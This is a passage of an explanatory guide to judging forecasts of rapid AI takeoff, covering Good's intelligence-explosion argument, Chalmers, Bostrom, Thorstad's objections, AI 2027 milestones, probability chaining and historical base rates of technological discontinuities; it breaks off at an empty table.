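# How to evaluate the reasoning behind forecasts of rapid AI takeoff

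## What forecasts of rapid takeoff claim

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff lasts months, or a few years at most. Forecasters who expect one mostly argue that AI systems would take over the work of improving AI, and that the improved systems would then do that work even better. Other forecasters think the process would take decades, or would speed up research a little and leave the world much as it was. The speed of takeoff would affect how long governments and companies have to notice that something has gone wrong and react.

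### Good's argument and its modern form

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

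The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left one step implicit: the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than the one before. The argument doesn't specify how fast this happens, so a machine that needed ten years to design a slightly better one would satisfy every step. The argument also doesn't show that the gains stay the same size. If successive generations improved by 40%, 20%, 10% and so on, ability would level off at about twice its starting level.

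This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. Ord uses the term very broadly, including cases in which humans still do almost all of the work and cases in which the gains soon stop. In that sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way, since AI helps to write the code of new AI systems, but this doesn't show whether a rapid takeoff will follow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, meant something narrower in September 2026. He expected models to improve themselves without human intervention before long, as Insurance Journal reported in *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Evaluating a forecast that uses the term therefore requires knowing which meaning the forecaster intends.

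Pachocki also signed the most prominent recent statement of the argument, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper describes a workforce instead of Good's single machine. As AI gets better at AI research and development, it adds to the effective number of researchers, and the larger workforce produces better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. The paper focuses on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive the acceleration, without more computing hardware. A company can put an improved AI system to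 work on research almost at once, while new chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

They also name four factors that work against rapid takeoff: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time. Much of the dispute over rapid takeoff is about how strong these factors are.

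### When it starts, how long it lasts, whether it breaks the trend

A takeoff can start late and still be short, though people often confuse its start date with its length. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the median date for the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, still gave a 30% chance that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

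The opposite combination is common too. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe from AI now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years, but expect it to change the physical world very slowly. AGI loosely means AI that matches people across intellectual work. Cotra notes that forecasters with the earliest dates tend to use a less demanding definition, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it would if they measured it from a more demanding milestone.

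Some forecasts also predict a discontinuity, a jump well above what past progress on the same measure would suggest. Forecasters who expect one often argue from human evolution, in which a modest change in brains seems to have produced a huge gain in ability. But a takeoff can be rapid without a discontinuity, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an index of AI research ability stands at 100 when AI matches the best human team. The last two doublings before that point took 16 and 12 months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the next three take 9 months, just under 7 and about 5. The first ten doublings after AI matches the team, roughly a thousandfold rise, take 34 months. This takeoff is rapid, but someone who had plotted the index and seen the doublings shorten could have predicted every later value.

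Now suppose the index doubles every 12 months, but after a year a new method raises it from 200 to 1,600 in a single month. That month contains three years of ordinary progress, so it is a discontinuity. If the old pace then resumes, the same thousandfold rise still takes a little over seven years.

Whether a curve counts as discontinuous also depends on the trend fitted to past data. In the first case, an observer who assumed a fixed doubling time of 12 months would see the curve move further and further from the trend, while a more careful observer would see the trend continue.

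### How forecasters measure takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs only by how long they last. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most of what forecasters in 2026 call a fast or rapid takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale. Showing that AI will not become superintelligent over a weekend does not refute a forecast that it will do so over eighteen months.

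Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that uses world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. The test is mainly about the period before very powerful AI arrives, so takeoff could count as slow even if AI went from human level to superintelligence in six months, provided that weaker AI had already transformed the economy. The test doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is, but it is less useful for early warning because economic output may respond late, particularly if companies use their best systems internally first.

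*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, instead divided takeoff into research milestones. Its *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumed that the first milestone would arrive in March 2027, then estimated when the rest would follow if the computing power used for training did not grow.

| Milestone | Meaning | Median date | Speed of software progress, compared with humans working without AI |
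|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 (assumed) | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole of the best human researcher's job | July 2027 | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human researchers | November 2027 | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence | Vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000x |

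The median takeoff lasts about a year, but the 80% range for the last milestone runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. The milestones have also changed. In 2025 the definition of a superhuman AI researcher required it to work 30 times faster than the best humans, in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. By November 2026 the same group defined it as AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI, so comparing the two forecasts' dates for this milestone requires some care.

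The table's last column involves the distinction between labour uplift and the pace of progress, which matters for nearly all the evidence about takeoff. Labour uplift is how much more work researchers or engineers get done with AI help. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) tracks one kind, the speed-up AI gives software engineers at the leading companies. The pace of progress is how fast AI capability improves compared with a stated earlier period, so 2x means twice as fast. The two can differ greatly. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but overall software progress only about 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. For example, if coding takes up 80% of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project still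 takes 20.8% of its original time, which is a speed-up of less than 5 times.

A multiplier also needs a baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare a company that uses AI with the same company forbidden to use it. A comparison with last year's speed measures something different, since extra staff, money or hardware may account for part of the change.

Cotra measures takeoff by progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the average rate of the past 20 years or so, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, then produces in months, weeks or days technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, this feedback loop exists but has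 to run through factories and chip production as well as software, so the same transformation takes years. On a third view, which Cotra attributes to most sceptics, research goes modestly faster or merely avoids stagnation, and no takeoff happens.

Other forecasts convert easily into this unit. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years; if "a few" is five, that is 20 years of progress per year. Cotra's measure misses the early part of a software intelligence explosion because, as she says, on the fast view physical technology barely speeds up during that time.

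### Who expects what in late 2026

Forecasts have moved sharply earlier. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, every forecaster in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest arrival of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The forecasters changed their minds because METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

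Christiano's change is perhaps more striking, because he had long been known for the gradual view. In September he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November he was predicting very rapid progress very soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's date is for the end of a takeoff and Pachocki's "before long" is for its beginning, so we can't infer from either how long a takeoff would last.

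Chan and colleagues claim less than some headlines suggested. They take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years, but write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider one far from certain. Ord is more cautious about dates, but still found an explosion credible in a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

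Many sceptics of rapid takeoff remain, and Mowshowitz gives them a section of their own. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2025 that takeoff would be relatively slow. Cotra links to his argument when she describes people who expect AI to add perhaps half a percentage point to annual growth. The best figure for AI researchers at large is now old. In a 2023 survey, 53% thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*. The survey defined an intelligence explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years because AI had automated most research and development.

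### Good reasoning and a correct outcome

Good also thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that logs such forecasts, lists this prediction as failed. The failure suggests that Good underestimated how hard the first such machine would be to build, but it is very little evidence about whether that machine, once built, would design better ones. Conversely, someone who picked 2027 at random might turn out to be right, but that would not make their reasoning any better.

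Probabilistic forecasts widen the gap. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027* (2025), later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. If AGI did not arrive in 2027, that would count somewhat against their forecast but would not refute it. Or suppose one forecaster gives a rapid takeoff a 60% chance and another gives it 20%. If it happens, the outcome favours the first forecaster by only three to one, which is weak evidence of whose reasoning was sound.

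In any case, the outcome comes too late to be of much use. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking. Some forecasts may also never be tested. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments do slow it down, partly because they believed the forecast, nobody will learn whether it was right.

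Forecasts of rapid takeoff can be partly checked before the predicted takeoff. Kokotajlo and colleagues made their scenario concrete so that others could later judge who had been right. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. In November, the same group calculated from METR's estimate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Neither result is an observation of takeoff itself. Both can be true because they concern different quantities, but they show how much the assessment depends on the choice of measure.

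So readers have to judge these forecasts mostly by their reasoning. The tests below apply equally to forecasts of slow takeoff, which also depend on premises and a growth model, even when nobody writes them down. Tests of the argument come before tests of the people making it, because a good forecasting record doesn't make a false premise true.

1. Restate the forecast with dates, measures and conditions, and test each premise separately.
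2. Compare it with past technologies, to see how often anything similar has happened.
3. Check whether the feedback loop would speed up or fade.
4. Weigh the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research.
5. Look at how the forecasters' earlier predictions turned out.
6. Look for biases, in experts and futurists alike.
7. Have outside critics search the argument and its models for faults.
8. Run exercises, such as devil's advocacy, that make a group argue against its own view.
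9. Get opponents to work out together what they disagree about and what would change their minds.

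## Restating a forecast and testing its premises

The forecast "AI will take off once it can do its own research" is too vague to test. Two people can both accept it even if one expects the change to take a month and the other expects thirty years. To make it testable, a reader has to specify where the takeoff starts and ends, how to measure the distance between those points, how long the takeoff lasts, and under which conditions the forecast holds.

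### Fixing the terms

The start and end of the forecast period should be events that an outsider could recognise. "Human-level AI" is a poor starting point, because AI passed the best humans at some tasks years ago and still fails at others. "AI that does the whole job of a leading company's best research engineer" is better, though people could still argue about what the job includes.

"Singularity" is a poor end point for a similar reason. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word: a loose one (rapid change with unpredictable consequences), a strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a moderate one (Good's feedback process, whether or not anything becomes infinite). *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses a strict definition, under which capability must reach infinity by a finite date. Showing that this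 is physically impossible would refute the strict claim but not the moderate one.

The choice of measure can make the same growth look explosive or steady. If an index is 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 in successive years, its logarithm is 1, 2, 3 and 4. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which the argument for an explosion succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails. A measure with a practical meaning is safer, such as how many months of research at last year's pace a company now completes in a month.

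A forecast's conditions also need limits. Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of motivation and active prevention. He does not count everything that might stop a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the claim almost trivial. The condition "assuming no deliberate slowdown" raises the same problem. Unless the forecaster says beforehand whether a six-month delay for safety testing counts as a slowdown, almost any failure can be excused afterwards.

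The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027* supplies most of what a reader needs:

| Element | In the forecast | Question to settle before checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A superhuman coder exists | Which coding jobs must it be able to do? |
| End | AI is vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task | How much better is "vastly"? |
| Measure | Speed of software progress, compared with humans working without AI | How can anyone estimate the speed of a company that doesn't exist? |
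| Interval | 13 months at the median, from March 2027 to April 2028 | Does the interval stay the same if the start comes later? |
| Conditions | The computing power used for training does not grow | Would a deliberate slowdown void the forecast? |

Restated, the forecast is that if a superhuman coder appears and training computing power then stays constant, there is an even chance that AI vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task will exist within 13 months. Even in this form, the forecast is hard to refute because its 80% range runs past 2100. That leaves at least a 10% chance that such AI will arrive after nearly all current readers have died.

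Forecasts of slow takeoff also need restating in a form that could turn out false. For example, "AI will spread gradually, like electricity" could become "in the ten years after AI first does the whole job of a top research engineer, world output will never double in less than four years".

### Writing out the premises

The next step is to write the argument as numbered premises and mark how each one is supported. Observed means that it has already happened. Extrapolated means that it continues a measured trend, and assumed means that it rests mainly on judgement. The argument for a software intelligence explosion comes out roughly like this:

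| | Premise | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI already does useful work in AI research | Observed |
| 2 | AI will do nearly all of that work as well as top researchers | Extrapolated, from shorter and better-defined tasks |
| 3 | A company will be able to run very many such AI researchers | Extrapolated, from today's running costs |
| 4 | They will greatly speed up progress even if computing power for experiments stays fixed | Mostly assumed |
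| 5 | Each improvement will help to produce the next one at least as quickly | Mostly assumed |
| 6 | This will continue until AI is far beyond human ability | Assumed |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating evidence for premise 1 as evidence for the other premises, because AI doing a growing share of research work does not show that each cycle of improvement keeps adding to the capacity for the next. Improving one component also may not make a system better at research in general.

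Premise 6 often goes unstated. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares it with forecasts of world population. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued in the same way. The world now has a little over eight billion people. The trend was real, but the forecast also depended on the premise that it would last.

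### Combining the probabilities

The probability that all five uncertain premises, 2 to 6, are true is the product of each one's probability given that all the earlier ones are true. Suppose a reader instead gives each premise a probability of 0.8 on its own and multiplies these to get 0.33. That would be right if the premises were independent, meaning that learning that one was true would not change the odds of the others. But if AI does nearly all AI research, many predicted obstacles have already turned out to be weak, which should make a reader more confident about the later premises. If premise 2 has a probability of 0.8 and each later premise has a probability of 0.95 given the earlier ones, the result is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or 0.65.

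The way one premise comes true can also make another less likely. If AI reached expert level (premise 2) only by using a huge amount of computing power for each task, a company could run fewer copies, which would make premise 3 less likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that AI could become superintelligent suddenly, thinks that people should avoid this kind of calculation altogether. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, whereas prediction markets gave 74%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the same argument, points out that the original 2%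 might still have been reasonable, because unlikely things do happen. The error was to assume that Trump's chance at each remaining stage would still be no better than 50% after he had passed four.

Yudkowsky identifies three faults in estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. People don't judge each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, and even those who know they should tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages.

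Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors could ever revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already took the earlier steps into account and that he had left out other routes because they were much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases before calling the method a fallacy, which seems fair. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so the trouble comes from the numbers people put into it, and one politician's nomination is weak evidence of how often those numbers are too low.

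People can also overestimate a forecast's probability. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the finding that people fail to multiply the probabilities of a chain of independent events, which makes a long chain seem likelier than it is. Leaving out premises also makes the estimate too high. If the reader who reached 0.65 had forgotten two necessary premises, each with a probability of 0.7 given the rest, the answer should have been 0.32.

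Other routes to the same outcome raise the total probability. Suppose the software argument has a probability of 0.33 and, if it fails, there is still a 0.2 chance of a rapid takeoff through faster chip production. The total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or 0.46. So refuting one argument for rapid takeoff doesn't reduce the probability of rapid takeoff to zero. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a long list of routes can also mislead, because small overestimates add up. Six independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 47%, not the 60% you get by adding them. If all six depend on AI doing research without human help, the total could be little more than 10%.

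Listing a forecast's premises is more useful than multiplying their probabilities. Two people who disagree about the overall probability can use the list to find which premise they disagree about, even if neither trusts the multiplication. Anyone who does multiply should compare the result with their direct estimate of the outcome's probability. A large gap is a reason to re-examine both.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

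In 2010, Chalmers restated Good's argument as a set of premises. He uses "AI+" for AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless something prevents it, human-level AI will arrive before long, AI+ will follow soon after, and AI++ will follow soon after that.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever a system's intelligence rises, its skill at designing other intelligent systems rises in proportion. Under this thesis, a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. At 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gains instead shrink each generation, as they do in Ord's example, ability levels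 off.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His main reply is that small differences in ability can have large results: Alan Turing helped to design the computer, while the average person did not. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that it can't support a claim about dozens of later generations. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at designing computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at design. Both objections seem right. Two years after making the argument, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on this thesis.

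Someone could accept Chalmers's whole argument and still expect a slow takeoff, because by "soon after" he means within decades, and by "before long" he means within centuries. The 49 generations would take less than a year at one a week but 49 years at one a year, so the proportionality thesis alone doesn't determine the speed of takeoff. To argue for a fast takeoff, Chalmers adds the separate premise that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

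The structure of the argument is stronger than the evidence for its premises. The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers shows that some self-amplifying ability, such as programming, would be enough, provided that the abilities people care about rise with it. That correlation is a separate premise, since AI that became vastly better at programming might not become equally good at running biology experiments or negotiating treaties.

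### Bostrom's optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence changes as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. The equation is close to a definition, so the forecast comes from what Bostrom assumes about the two quantities, not from the equation itself.

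He expects optimisation power to rise steeply after what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than outside work does. The chapter summary *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how far away this point can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement would save them 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop has almost no effect. Google would be much nearer the crossover if its products did most of its employees' work.

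Bostrom's best-known model also assumes that recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Let I be the system's ability, starting at 1. Outside researchers supply a constant effort of 1, the system adds effort equal to I, and recalcitrance is 1/I. Then

dI/dt = c × I × (1 + I),

where the constant c is set so that outside effort alone would double the system's ability every 18 months. Ability doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. These match the figures that Thorstad reports for the model.

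The predicted rise is so fast almost entirely because of the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and nothing else changes, the thousandfold rise takes more than 13 years. If it increases in proportion to ability, the rise takes over 2,000 years. Both of these versions begin at the same pace as the original forecast.

To support the idea of falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that ability has doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software, while the effort going into it stayed about constant. Thorstad rejects both assumptions. Computers did not become twice as intelligent each time the number of transistors on a chip doubled, and the effort did not stay constant. By 2014, a given rate of chip improvement took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, so on those figures recalcitrance was rising.

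Bostrom also suggests that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by drawing on resources it had not yet used, for example by reading the whole Library of Congress or moving to more hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks why the AI's developers would not have used such easy gains before it reached human level. This objection has held up well, because companies now train language models on much of the public internet long before the models match human experts. The claim about optimisation power has held up well too. If a company could run millions of AI researchers, the effort going into AI would rise enormously, and a forecaster could defend a rapid takeoff even if recalcitrance stayed constant or rose slowly.

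### The argument from human evolution

Humans and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, yet humans have since built cities and spacecraft. If a modest biological change had such a large effect, a modest change to an AI system might too.

Christiano replies that evolution selected for short-term reproductive success, not for the ability to build a civilisation, and early steps towards culture may have done little to help individual animals reproduce. Once those abilities became useful they developed quickly, which makes the record look abrupt. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so they should find and exploit the intermediate steps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of arguments by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a similar point. It also suggests that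 human success may owe more to groups sharing what they know than to any great advantage in individual brains.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broke Christiano's reply into two premises. One is that fairly simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, so evolution missed an easy gain. Ngo put the probability of this at about 50%. Culture might instead become useful abruptly. If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through ten animals on average before one gets it wrong, and at 95% it passes through twenty. A small improvement in copying would then have a large effect, even under ideal selection.

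The other premise is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change. Ngo put the probability of this at only 30%, partly because the field had neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised them. He added that developers understand little of what happens inside the systems they train, and may be unable to specify the abilities they want. They could therefore miss such changes for some of the same reasons that evolution did.

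Multiplying Ngo's figures gives Christiano's reply a 15% chance of holding, and a commenter asked why Ngo had not shifted much further towards expecting a sudden takeoff. Ngo answered that each further step into the details made him less sure they were still arguing about the right thing, and left out more relevant considerations. This is a sensible reason to limit how much a chain of premises changes a forecast.

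Human evolution is therefore some evidence that a small change can have a large effect, but it's weak evidence about AI. We can't use it to predict when a takeoff would happen, and it didn't involve recursive self-improvement, because early humans did not redesign their own brains.

### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

The argument from evolution can support two different forecasts. Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) distinguishes them as sudden emergence and explosive aftermath. Under sudden emergence, a long run of mostly inconsequential systems ends with a jump to an extremely capable one. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* describes this as "a discontinuity to (rather than from) AGI". Under explosive aftermath, the large change comes after AGI exists. People often argue for one forecast and then rely on the other.

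The distinction matters more now than when Garfinkel drew it. Companies have released a long series of increasingly useful systems since 2020, which is strong evidence against one powerful machine arriving in a world of feeble ones, but much weaker evidence against explosive progress after AGI. A gradual approach to AGI gives people more warning, but it doesn't guarantee slow progress afterwards.

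AI Impacts' review mostly concerns jumps. AI Impacts started from the view that large jumps are rare in technology generally, which the next section examines, and then asked whether there is some special reason to expect one near AGI. It found none of the arguments for one convincing, but regarded the question as open.

| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' reply | What is left of it |
|---|---|---|
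| Larger brains seem to bring large gains, so more hardware might too | If hardware is a cheap way to improve AI, developers will already be using a lot of it | A jump is possible if hardware suddenly becomes more useful |
| Intelligence may rest on one simple idea | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | It needs evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions cause jumps |
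| Once one AGI exists, its owner can run many copies | This is true of all software, and each copy replaces a slightly worse program | Copying can enlarge a jump that has some other cause |
| A new technology may start at a high level on some new measure | If the measure mattered, some broader and older measure would jump too | One important counterexample would reopen the question |
| AlphaZero, which mastered several board games, may have been a jump | One case among many areas of progress is little evidence | A confirmed jump on a measure people had been trying to improve would count for more |
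| AI good enough to replace a person will be far better than people at some parts of the job | People can use computers for those parts beforehand | It still applies to abilities that AI cannot lend to people, such as speed |
| Steady progress can cross a threshold, as when boats can first reach the next island | If a large reward lies beyond the threshold, people will pay more to reach it, so value for money rises smoothly | Technical measures can still jump |
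| AI slightly better than humans may be worth far more than AI slightly worse | Human skill varies widely between people and tasks | It would be stronger if the human range turned out to be narrow |

AI Impacts treated the intelligence explosion separately, because a feedback loop can produce very fast growth without any single jump. It argued that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely dominate the world, so a forecaster needs a reason to think this one is exceptional. It named two things that would strengthen the case: a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, and quantitative models that predict very fast growth from measured relationships. Forecasters have since built several such models, so this verdict needs revisiting more than the others. A model should count for more if its inputs are measured rather than guessed.

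### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad gives a detailed philosophical critique of the growth premises. He argues against the strong claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is slower than most advocates have in mind.

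He first objects that such growth is extraordinary and therefore needs extraordinary evidence. This is a fair objection to the demanding claim. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author answer by distinguishing a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They think the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and is supported by much better arguments. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

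Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that AI researchers would face the same problem, because it comes from the supply of undiscovered ideas. But his own example of computer chips shows that falling research productivity need not stop growth. Chips kept improving at the same rate while research productivity fell eighteenfold, because companies spent far more on research. So the dispute is about whether AI could increase research effort faster than the problems get harder.

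That depends partly on whether twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. In the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one commenter thought they would not, since identical copies share blind spots and a company staffed by them would produce groupthink. Davidson's co-author replied that a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, whereas every copy of an excellent researcher is excellent, and copies can retrain and develop new ideas. Both effects are plausible, but neither side had measured them.

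The next objection is that bottlenecks limit the speed-up. If nine tenths of a process becomes faster and the rest doesn't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. This is a strong argument against unlimited growth but a weaker one against rapid takeoff, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into one. The limit is lower when the slow part is larger, and if half the work can't be accelerated, the process can at most double in speed.

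Physical limits will also stop growth eventually, and Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist but sees little reason to think human intelligence is close to them. A software intelligence explosion wouldn't require smaller transistors, though it would eventually run out of better algorithms for existing chips. The objection is therefore strong only if it includes an estimate of how much improvement is still possible.

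Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. But the chess and Go results depend on the scale, which is Elo points. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a given reliability, has grown exponentially for several years. A forecaster who relies on it should say whether doubling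 the length of a task means doubling anything we would call intelligence.

How much these objections weaken a forecast depends on how much progress it predicts. Thorstad accepts that ideas becoming harder to find may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and he directs the objection at growth over many orders of magnitude. A forecast that AI research will go ten times faster for two years therefore needs much less support than a forecast that AI will become a thousand times more capable than people.

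## Comparing the forecast with past technologies

Forecasters can estimate how likely an event is by counting how often similar events happened before, even if they don't know exactly how it would happen. The wiki article *Inside vs. outside view* calls this the outside view and calls reasoning from the details of the case the inside view. For example, a team estimating how long it will take to design a curriculum can add up the time needed for each step in its plan (the inside view) or find out how long earlier teams took (the outside view).

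The past cases form a reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. If 3 out of 60 earlier technologies made a sudden jump, the base rate is 5%, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about AI would start at 5%. What the forecaster knows about AI then moves the estimate up or down. The starting point determines how strong the evidence must be to reach a given probability. To get from 5% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 19 times as probable if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, and starting from 1% raises that to 99 times.

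### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, is an attempt to build such a base rate. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped, then looked for historical data on measures that would show a jump. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, explosives, bridges, book production and chess programs.

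AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump in years of past progress. If a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and a new invention raises it by 40, it has advanced by 20 years' worth of past progress at once. The method then subtracts the time since the previous data point, so if that point was a year old, the discontinuity is 19 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios. If a measure has been doubling every five years and suddenly rises eightfold, it has advanced by 15 years' worth of progress.

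AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. A discontinuity was "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. Ten events caused discontinuities that were both large and robust. They include these:

| Event | Measure | Years of past progress | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
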